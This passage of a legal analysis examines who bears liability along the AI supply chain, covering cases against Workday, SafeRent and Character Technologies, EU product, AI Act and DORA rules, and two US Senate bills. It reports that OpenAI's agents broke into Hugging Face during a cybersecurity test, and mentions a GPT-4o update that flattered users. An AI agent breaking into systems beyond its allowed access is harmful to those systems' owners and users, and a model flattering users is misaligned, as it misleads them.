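To hold Workday liable as an agent, the plaintiffs also have to show that a particular practice had a disparate impact on a protected group. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over forty to join a nationwide collective action on the age claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

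In its latest filings, Workday disputes the link between its software and the rejections. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and refuse to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, and applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups.

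That comparison is a reason not to attribute every rejection to the software. But it does not show that the software had no effect on older applicants, because employers reject most applicants anyway. If employers rejected 95% of older applicants with the features on and 90% with them off, both groups would report mostly rejections, even though the features had halved an older applicant's chance of getting through. The plaintiffs need rejection rates by age, and Workday says the data they obtained contain no ages.

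The plaintiffs suing Workday have also lost access to some of the best evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results, according to Duane Morris's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Other suppliers could do the same by running their tests through lawyers. A lender that needs a supplier's test results for its own validation should get a right to them in the contract, because it may not get them in a lawsuit.

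The plaintiffs have won on other points this year. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in June Judge Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, including those of people who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their headquarters in California. Judge Lin also held that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, so the claim against Workday does not require proof that each employer was liable.

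Workday may still defeat the age claim on appeal. HR Dive reports that Workday argues federal age law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, a view two federal appeals courts share. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She will hear the November motions on 9 March 2027.

### Louis v. SafeRent

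SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, has already paid to settle a lawsuit over its scores. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a long record of paying rent on time, applied for an apartment in 2021 with a housing voucher that would have covered much of the rent. The building's manager rejected her because of a low SafeRent score and told her that it could not override the result.

Louis and others sued SafeRent in federal court in May 2022. They alleged that its score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the value of vouchers, and so had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent replied that landlords, not SafeRent, decided whom to accept. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the housing discrimination claims proceed.

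The federal Fair Housing Act bans making housing "unavailable" to someone because of race and does not limit this ban to landlords, so the plaintiffs did not need to call SafeRent an agent. To win, they would have had to identify the policy that caused the unequal results. SafeRent could then have defended the policy as serving a legitimate need, and the plaintiffs could have answered that a less discriminatory method would meet the same need.

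SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent also agreed not to score applicants who use vouchers for five years, unless an independent organisation has validated the score for those applicants. This helps future applicants more than the money does, because it applies to every landlord that buys SafeRent's scores, while suing a single landlord could have changed only that landlord's practice.

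The theory could fit a company that sells a score for mortgage applicants, since refusing a loan can make a home unavailable. It fits a foundation model provider only loosely. SafeRent chose the inputs to its score and knew that landlords would use it to accept or reject tenants, whereas a provider whose model processes a mortgage file has chosen neither the inputs nor the use. The plaintiffs would also have to identify a policy, which might be in the lender's instructions rather than the model, and they would need to examine both to tell.

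### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Plaintiffs can also sue under product liability, and one has done so against a company behind the one that dealt with the user. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. In October 2024, she sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Google rehired them and licensed the company's technology in August 2024.

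In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas in the conversations. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

Garcia's main theory against Google was that it had supplied a component of a defective product. American product law generally makes a component supplier liable in either of two situations:

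1. The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The judge found that Garcia had alleged enough about Google's part in building its technology into the app. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided the app maker's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. Garcia alleged that Google knew from its own internal work that the technology was dangerous and still provided computing services.

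In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or what Google had contributed. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges may follow it but don't have to.

Like other product liability claims, the component theory suits injured patients best. The patient disabled by the invented blood thinner could argue that Whisper was defective in itself because it wrote text when nobody was speaking. Nabla's retraining would weaken that argument, since Nabla's product no longer used the model as OpenAI released it. The second route looks worse for the patient because publishing a model for anyone to download involves little participation in Nabla's design. It might work better against Microsoft, which announced with Epic that the two companies would build OpenAI's models into Epic's records software.

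Under the second route, a provider that sends engineers to help a hospital use its model safely also takes on more liability risk than one that only sells access, because the engineers' help counts as taking part in the design. Courts could reduce this problem by asking whether the provider's help caused the defect, as the rule requires, and not just whether it helped.

Anthropic's work with FIS on its agent also looks like substantial participation. But a mistake would most likely cause an account holder only financial loss, which product liability generally does not cover.

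### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can sue a developer without any of these links between supplier and customer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack that July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state claims that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result.

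The case is a public enforcement action against OpenAI as a developer and does not concern a bank, insurer or hospital. OpenAI was running its own agents in its own test, so it had no separate deployer to blame. If the case produces a ruling on what safeguards a careful developer should have, injured patients and borrowers could cite it in negligence claims, but they would still have to show that missing safeguards caused their harm.

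### When an institution sues its supplier

The most direct test would be a suit by a bank, insurer or hospital to recover its losses from its AI supplier. One obstacle is that courts sometimes refuse to let a company pass on the cost of its own discrimination. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under the main federal employment discrimination law has no right to make another wrongdoer pay a share. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court stopped an apartment developer from making its architect cover its full loss from buildings that were inaccessible to disabled people. The court thought owners would take less care if they could shift the whole loss.

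If a court applied that reasoning to a lender, the lender might not be able to enforce even a generous indemnity for discrimination claims. If applicants sued OpenAI as a participant in the decision and OpenAI demanded an indemnity from the lender, the same reasoning could protect the lender. Each company would then bear whatever a court ordered it to pay.

Private arbitration would keep many of these disputes out of public view, and settlements usually require confidentiality. The liability cap also makes many claims not worth pursuing. If the lender can recover at most $3 million and has a 30% chance of winning, the claim is worth about $900,000 on average, and a difficult arbitration with expert witnesses could easily cost that much. Delta's claim in *Delta v. CrowdStrike* was large enough to justify the cost of a lawsuit.

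The lender may also need the supplier, because the lender's staff may have built their work around the model. Switching would mean validating a new model while in a dispute with the company that runs the old one. A credit for next year's fees or early access to a corrected version might be worth more to the lender than a contested award.

Timing is another difficulty. To claim against the provider, the lender has to say that the model wrongly refused thousands of people, and those people's lawyers could use that statement against the lender. The lender therefore has reason to settle with the applicants first, but the contract or the law may set a deadline for its claim against the provider. It can ask the provider to suspend the deadline, and that agreement would also be made in private.

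UnitedHealth and naviHealth avoid this conflict in the Lokken case because one group owns both. Independent companies are more likely to have a public dispute if their contract sends disagreements to court, as Nabla's does, or if one goes bankrupt and someone else takes over its claims. A listed bank might also have to tell investors about a large loss, so its annual report could reveal a failed model before any court file does.

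## European law on the AI supply chain

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will give a patient injured by a faulty AI tool a much clearer claim against companies further up the supply chain than an American patient has, but it will do very little for a borrower wrongly refused a loan. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The AI Act gives each company in the chain duties to meet before anything goes wrong, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial supervisors examine some technology suppliers directly.

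### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a "provider" as any company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. That includes integrators and, in some cases, banks. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's credit.

| Role under the Act | Example | Main duties | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
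| Provider of a general-purpose model | OpenAI or Anthropic | Document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | An integrator that sells a credit-scoring product | Manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | A bank that uses the product | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs | The same dates |

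Article 53 requires a model provider to tell companies that build on its model what tasks the model is meant for, how to connect to it, which uses are forbidden, what type of data it was trained on and where the data came from. The information must be good enough for those companies to understand the model's abilities and limits. Heaton (2026), in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, calls this the quieter and more useful of the changes that matter to ordinary businesses.

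The model provider must also record how it tested the model and what it found, but it has to give that record only to the authorities, and only if they request it. In a case like the GPT-4o update, the European Commission's AI Office might learn of the testers' doubts without a bank ever hearing of them. A bank that buys a finished product has no right to the model provider's documents and depends on the integrator's instructions.

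These duties do not apply to every model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to be general-purpose, so OpenAI probably has no duties under Article 53 to a company that builds on Whisper.

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model providers until a year later, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission took its first formal step in late August 2026, when it asked several providers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, Heaton reports.

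### Credit scoring and insurance pricing

The Act lists systems meant to assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also lists systems meant to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list does not include car insurance or claims handling by private insurers, so a tool like Shift Claims would generally fall outside it. FIS's agent for money-laundering cases probably would too, because it does not assess anyone's credit.

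If a bank buys a lending product from an integrator, the integrator is the system's provider and the bank is its deployer. Under Article 26, the bank has to use the product as instructed and make sure the data it feeds in are relevant. It must tell applicants that it is using the system and keep the logs for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and alert the provider. Before first use, it has to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. A refused applicant can ask the bank, and only the bank, to explain the part the system played.

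Article 25 makes the bank the provider instead in three situations:

1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies such a system.
3. It turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is, for example by using a general chatbot to rate loan applicants.

The lender with the $60 million loss would be the provider from the start, even without Article 25, because it developed a credit-scoring system for its own use by connecting a foundation model to its loan software. It would have to document the system's design, show that it was accurate and govern the data behind it, including data that only the model provider has seen. A competitor that bought a finished product built on the same model would have much lighter duties.

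When a customer makes a system high-risk in this way, the original provider normally has to supply information and technical access. The law firm Steptoe notes an exception if the provider expressly ruled out such a change. OpenAI's ban on credit decisions without human review may not qualify, because a scoring system with human review is still high-risk. A flat ban would be safer for OpenAI. It would then owe no help to a customer that ignored the ban, although it would still owe the Article 53 documents to anyone building on its model.

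A health insurer faces similar questions if it uses a foundation model to summarise applicants' medical records before an underwriter sets the price. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human decision, but never a system that profiles people. A summary that picks out an applicant's risk factors closely resembles profiling, so the insurer would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

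### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The credit and insurance systems are in the first group, while AI in a medical device that needs outside certification is generally in the second.

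The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay among eight changes, along with a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

A system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore launch a credit model in November 2027 and avoid the provider's duties, though perhaps not for long. Model providers retire versions quickly, and moving to a new foundation model could well count as a significant change.

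Authorities can fine a company that breaks the Act, but the Act does not itself entitle an injured person to compensation, which has to come from liability law.

### When software becomes a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and, like it, imposes strict liability on manufacturers. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. Its recitals, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), include AI systems and software that customers access through the cloud.

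The new law's original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but a correction published in May 2026 changed this to after 8 December. The old law still governs earlier products. GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released in September, therefore falls under the old law unless OpenAI substantially modifies it. Models are replaced quickly, so most of those in use should come under the new law within a year or two.

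A model provider can still make one argument about scope, because the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice used similar reasoning in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader had a bad skin reaction, and the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

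A transcription tool that adds words nobody spoke has probably failed at its basic function, whereas the newspaper still worked as a newspaper. Lawmakers also listed AI systems as software that can cause damage "through its execution". No court has decided the point, and a model provider could argue that a wrong drug name, like the newspaper's error, is just wrong information.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, including a user's lapse of concentration, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This matters for medical AI because vendors rely heavily on telling clinicians to check the output.

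### A patient in a French hospital

Suppose the patient with the invented blood thinner had been treated in France, and the note-taking product had come onto the market in 2027. The directive covers personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. She could claim her medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain and suffering if French law allows it.

Nabla would be the manufacturer and the obvious defendant. Under Article 13, a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so Nabla could not reduce what it owed the patient by blaming the doctor who approved the note. In *Sampson*, by contrast, the physicians' role helped the American developer avoid a negligence claim. Nabla could still argue that its product was not defective because a tool designed for a doctor's review is safe enough as a whole, but that argument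 gets weaker the more often doctors miss such errors in practice.

In 2011 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a faulty heated mattress burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery at a hospital in Besançon. The hospital had only used the mattress, so its liability was a matter for French law, and France was free to hold it liable without fault. A hospital that builds its own tool, as Vanderbilt did, could count as a manufacturer under the directive.

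The patient may also be able to sue the company behind the foundation model, depending on how the integrator got the model. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If OpenAI's release of Whisper qualifies for this exemption, the integrator alone is liable for any fault that came from Whisper. A patient could argue that it doesn't qualify because OpenAI is a commercial company, but lawmakers did not regard putting software in an open repository as a commercial activity in itself.

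A provider that sells access to its model is in a much worse position. The directive covers components, including digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, and a model reached through an API fits that description well. If the model was defective and made the whole product defective, the patient could recover full compensation from either company. She would not have to show that the provider took part in designing the product, which one route to liability in American component law requires. The provider could escape liability if it proved that the defect came from the integrator's design or from instructions the integrator gave it.

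### Proving the defect

The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. But once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the defendant would have to compile. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A defendant can ask the court to protect its trade secrets, but it cannot withhold everything on that ground.

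The court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The European Union gave the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity, and a patient does not have to explain them to get the presumption. For example, a patient who had paused for ten seconds before the drug appeared in the transcript could cite the Whisper research, which measured how often related models invent text during silence, as evidence that a defect was likely. An American patient might instead have to propose a safer design.

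The deletion of the audio would still weaken her case, because the presumption of defect for failing to disclose applies only to evidence the defendant has, and Nabla would no longer have the recording. Breaking a mandatory safety rule also creates a presumption of defect, so she would be in a stronger position if the law had required the product to keep logs and it hadn't kept them. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but software that only writes notes usually isn't high-risk.

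The directive's disclosure rules also apply only to the parties to the case. To see a model provider's training records under these rules, the patient has to sue the model provider, not just the integrator.

### Faults that arrive with an update

Manufacturers used to have a good defence if a product became defective after they sold it. The new directive removes that defence for software the manufacturer still controls, and it treats the ability to send updates as control. If an update in March made a hospital's model worse and someone was injured as a result in April, the provider could not defend itself by arguing that the model had worked properly in January. The provider can also be liable for not supplying an update that the product needed to stay safe.

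Under the directive, releasing a better version does not in itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a provider need not delay fixing a bug for fear of admitting a fault.

A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. What the company itself knew does not matter, so the defence is less generous than it sounds for AI, where researchers often understand a fault only later. It would have failed for the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI could have tested for flattery, though few of that update's effects would have counted as injuries. Member states can also remove the defence for certain products.

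### Which company pays in the end

Article 15 bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract, and bars member states from capping it. A contract that caps liability at twelve months' fees therefore doesn't limit what an injured patient can claim, though it may still almost entirely determine how the companies divide the loss.

Suppose an integrator pays a patient €2 million for harm caused by a fault in a foundation model, and it paid the model's provider €100,000 in the past year. The directive lets the integrator seek recourse from the provider, but "in accordance with national law". If national law enforces the usual contractual cap, which limits the provider's liability to the past year's fees, the integrator recovers only €100,000, or 5% of what it paid the patient.

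The integrator's lawyers could reasonably counter that larger providers cannot contract out of recourse claims. The directive expressly lets small software companies, which in EU terms have fewer than 50 staff, agree with an integrator that it will not seek recourse from them. Lawmakers would hardly have needed that rule if every company could already do so. The provider would answer that the directive leaves recourse to national law and bans only limits on what the victim can claim. The provider's reading seems closer to the text, but the question is very likely to be litigated.

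The customer's indemnity could shift the loss further downstream. If the patient sued the model provider directly and won, a provider with terms like OpenAI's of May 2025 could demand the money back from the integrator. The directive does not clearly prevent this. The patient would be paid either way, but the company that made the faulty model might bear none of the cost.

Health insurers may be able to avoid the liability caps in AI companies' contracts. Under Article 5, someone who has taken over an injured person's rights can also bring a claim, and in many European countries a public health insurer takes over part of those rights when it pays for treatment. The insurer never signed the AI company's terms, so no cap binds it. A hospital that had settled with the patient might try to claim in the same way, but the company would argue that the hospital had accepted the cap. A single insurer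 may cover thousands of people injured by the same model, which makes it a more serious opponent than any one of them.

### National laws that are not ready

Member states have to turn the directive into national law, also by 9 December. At least one country, Austria, will miss the deadline. Consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and five days before the deadline the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

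Until Austria implements the directive, an injured patient there generally cannot rely on it against a private company. Courts have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. This may be enough to treat software as a product, but probably not to create new presumptions. A patient who loses money because of the delay may have a claim against the Austrian state.

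### A borrower refused a loan

If a bank refuses a borrower a €200,000 mortgage because of a faulty model, and the only other willing lender charges one percentage point more, the borrower pays about €2,000 extra in the first year and a similar amount each year for years afterwards. The borrower cannot recover this money under the directive, because its recitals exclude purely financial losses (known as pure economic loss), along with discrimination and breaches of privacy.

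Besides limiting which losses can be recovered, the directive defines defectiveness by safety rather than fitness for use, so a credit model could be badly inaccurate without being defective. A borrower who became clinically depressed after being refused a loan could claim for psychological injury, but would have to convince a court that a loan model can be unsafe. The lender cannot recover its own losses under the directive either, which covers only harm suffered by natural persons.

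The same gap affects people who lose money through AI agents. *Agents IA* (2026), ActuIA's article on JPMorgan leaving such losses with the customer, explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

A refused borrower has other options. EU law bans discrimination by race or sex in services such as lending. Since 20 November 2026, consumers whose credit assessment involved automated processing have also had the right to get an explanation and a human review from the lender.

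Data protection law can reach somewhat further up the supply chain. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, makes an automated decision itself when a lender draws heavily on its score. EU law restricts such decisions, and people can claim compensation for harm caused by violations, including financial loss. An integrator that sells credit scores could face such claims. A model provider that handles loan files only on the lender's instructions is normally a "processor", whose liability is much narrower.

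### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which could have helped this borrower. It published the proposal in September 2022 alongside its draft of the new product law, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The directive would have covered fault-based claims under national law, and so any kind of loss for which national law allows compensation.

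The draft would have given courts two main tools. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and would have presumed that a company that refused had breached its duty of care. If the claimant established carelessness that had probably influenced the system's output, the court could also have presumed that the carelessness caused the output.

The borrower could have used both. If the integrator's documents showed that it had never tested its scoring product on self-employed applicants, and the borrower was self-employed, the court could have presumed that the missing test led to the refusal. The borrower would still have had to prove the loss. The outcome would also have depended on where the case was heard, because French law compensates financial harm caused by carelessness quite readily, while German law usually requires the breach of a specific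 protective rule.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics had argued that the AI Act and product liability law were enough and that a third set of rules would burden companies. Supporters blamed lobbying. The proposal was indeed stuck, but the argument that product liability law made it unnecessary holds only for physical harm.

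Some members of the European Parliament want to try again. In an interview by Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of dividing responsibility along the supply chain. The centrist parties that usually support the Commission's president are divided, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member told the other side, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative", but product law already covers exploding chargers. The harder case for a new law is the borrower, who has no physical injury to show a court.

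### Direct oversight under DORA

DORA, which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, but not hospitals. Among other things, it requires contracts for technology services that support a critical or important function to give the institution and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and to include a way to exit. Canada's Guideline B-10 excuses institutions from such terms when a supplier refuses to negotiate, but DORA does not. Neither requires the supplier to accept any particular level of liability.

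On 31 July 2026, Europe's three financial supervisory authorities issued a statement on managing the risks of frontier AI models under DORA. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) predicts that the statement will lead customers to ask suppliers more questions about cybersecurity, resilience and subcontractors.

The three authorities can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it themselves, which the American agencies can do only partly under the Bank Service Company Act. They made their first designations on 18 November 2025, using financial firms' registers of technology contracts (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The 19 companies include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and FIS (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*).

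OpenAI and Anthropic are not subject to this direct oversight. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said AI developers would probably meet the criteria for it in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who helps lead the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. For now, if a European bank used FIS's agent, the overseers could examine FIS but would have no direct power over the company whose model the agent runs on.

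An overseer can demand information from a designated supplier, investigate and inspect it, and make recommendations. If the supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. For a model provider with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be about $820,000 a day, or $150 million over six months. The overseer cannot fine a supplier for rejecting its recommendations, but it can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service.

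These powers are largely untested. In July, PwC Legal (2026) noted that the authorities had taken no enforcement action against any designated supplier. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some of the designated companies are European subsidiaries, which could limit regulators' control over the parent. That would be a serious problem with an American model provider, whose training records are probably in California. Overseers can inspect premises outside the EU only if the company consents and the local authorities do not object.

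Another weakness of DORA, which it shares with other resilience rules, is that it suits outages better than wrong answers. If a model stayed online but refused too many borrowers, an overseer would have to interpret technology risk unusually broadly to ask how the provider had trained the model.

### The United Kingdom's critical third parties

The UK's regime is similar but smaller. Its rules took effect on 1 January 2025 and bind a supplier only once the Treasury designates it, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains. The Treasury named the first four in July 2026, all companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England and two other regulators have overseen them since 13 July, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Parliament's Treasury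 Committee had urged the government to designate AI providers as well as cloud companies, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026), but the first list includes no specialist model developer. The regulators cannot fine a designated supplier, but they can censure it publicly or restrict the services it sells to financial firms. They have had an agreement to cooperate with the European authorities since January 2026, so a model provider designated in both the UK and the EU might have to answer only one set of questions.

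## Opposing bills on developer liability in the United States

Two bills in the US Senate would treat an injured patient's claim against an AI developer in opposite ways. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would block the claim if the developer had disclosed enough about its product. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let the patient sue the developer in federal court, much as she could sue the maker of a faulty car. Both were still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* and BillTrack50, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. Some states have written their own rules, which other federal proposals could override.

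### The RISE Act

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* covers errors that an AI product makes while a "learned professional" is using it to serve a client. A learned professional is a licensed person, such as a doctor, who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment. A client is someone who has engaged the professional and relies on their advice.

These definitions suit hospitals much better than banks or insurers. A loan applicant does not engage the bank's underwriter, and a physician who reviews claims for a health insurer works for the insurer. If the lender with the $60 million loss let its model reject applicants automatically, no professional was using the model, so the provider would probably get no immunity.

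To get immunity, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Publish a model card that describes the product's training data, testing, performance, intended uses and limitations.
2. Publish the model specification, which includes the system prompt, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. The developer could remove trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explained each removal in writing.
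3. Give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and its appropriate uses.

The developer would have to update all this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only if the delay caused harm after that date. A developer could therefore wait almost a month before telling hospitals about a fault and still be immune for injuries in that time, unless a court found the silence reckless. A developer might even withdraw a version before the update was due, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, less than a week after releasing it.

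Immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. If a developer lost immunity, the patient could bring only the claims she has under state law today, and she would still have to prove them.

The disclosures could still be useful. A model card that described OpenAI's tests might have shown that none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The specification would probably not have revealed the cause, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users, and the bill covers only written guidance to raters.

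### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) on 29 September 2025. A developer would be liable if the claimant proved any one of these:

1. The developer designed the product carelessly, and this caused the harm.
2. It carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
3. The product did not live up to a specific promise the developer had made about it.
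4. The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even when someone misused it in a foreseeable way.

The fourth ground, strict liability, would apply even if the claimant had no contract with the developer. For a design claim, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. But a court could infer a defect from the circumstances if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

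The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, which American product liability law and the European directive generally leave out. A borrower wrongly refused a loan could therefore try to sue the model provider, though a court would have to decide what makes a lending model "not reasonably safe". The lender could not bring the same claim for its own $60 million, because the bill lets only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue, even though it describes its subject as harm to "business or consumer".

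A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. This would give developers a reason to define the intended use narrowly, since a hospital that used the product for anything else could be misusing it. OpenAI's terms already state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Those terms would not fully protect OpenAI, because the fourth ground for liability covers foreseeable misuse.

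The bill would also stop a developer from enforcing a contract term that "unreasonably limits liability" to a deployer for harm from a defective product. A cap that covers 5% of the lender's loss seems to fall under this rule, but the provider would argue that a sophisticated bank had agreed to it. The bill would ban terms that rule out "any forum or procedure", which might include the arbitration clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts. The European ban on waivers, by contrast, protects only the injured person. The bill does not mention terms that make the customer indemnify the developer, although these can shift just as much of the loss.

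### The invented blood thinner under each bill

The two bills would treat the patient who was disabled after Nabla's note-taking product invented a blood thinner very differently.

Under the RISE Act, both Nabla and OpenAI would count as developers, because the definition includes a company that modifies a model or sells it under its own name. Because the doctor was a licensed professional treating a patient, the patient could not sue Nabla over the error if Nabla had published its model card and specification and had told doctors that the product can invent text during silences. She would have to recover damages from the doctor and the hospital, which requires proof of careless treatment. If a careful doctor could also have missed the invented drug, she might recover nothing.

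The hospital could lose too, even if it had negotiated an indemnity from Nabla. The immunity in Lummis's bill covers "civil liability" for errors and is not limited to patients' claims, so Nabla could argue that it also blocks the hospital's claim under the contract. A court might well hold Nabla to a promise it had freely made, but the bill does not say whether the immunity covers such claims.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient could sue Nabla directly. A made-up drug that appears in the note when nobody was speaking looks like the kind of accident that a defect ordinarily causes. If she also sued the hospital under the bill, the court would have to dismiss the hospital on request, as long as Nabla was in the case and could pay. A doctor who reads a note too quickly is careless, but has not intentionally misused the product. The patient could still bring an ordinary malpractice claim, since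 the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

If Nabla were insolvent, the hospital could have to pay as if it had made the product. The bill, S. 2937, would let the hospital recover the money from the developer, but a claim against an insolvent company is worth little.

| Law | Who would probably pay the patient | What the hospital could recover from Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Current law and Nabla's published terms | Doctor and hospital | Probably nothing |
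| RISE Act, if Nabla met the conditions | Doctor and hospital, if they were careless | Nothing, perhaps even with a negotiated indemnity |
| RISE Act, if Nabla did not meet them | Same as current law | Same as current law |
| AI LEAD Act, with Nabla solvent | Nabla for a defect, doctor and hospital for malpractice | Possibly a share, if a court struck out Nabla's exclusions |
| AI LEAD Act, with Nabla insolvent | Hospital | A claim that is probably worthless |

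OpenAI would be more exposed under the AI LEAD Act than in Europe, because the bill has no exemption for open-source software. It also could not easily argue that Nabla's retraining was a substantial modification. A change counts as one only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and Whisper's licence allows anyone to modify the model. OpenAI's best defence would be that Nabla's later changes caused the error.

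Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* questions whether it is fair that the AI LEAD Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. A developer that had set its prices expecting its liability cap to hold could not go back and charge more.

### Who could have prevented the error

Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that professionals must verify their AI tools' outputs and stand behind the resulting advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). This is persuasive in the blood thinner case, since the doctor heard the conversation and Nabla could not have learned from testing what this patient said.

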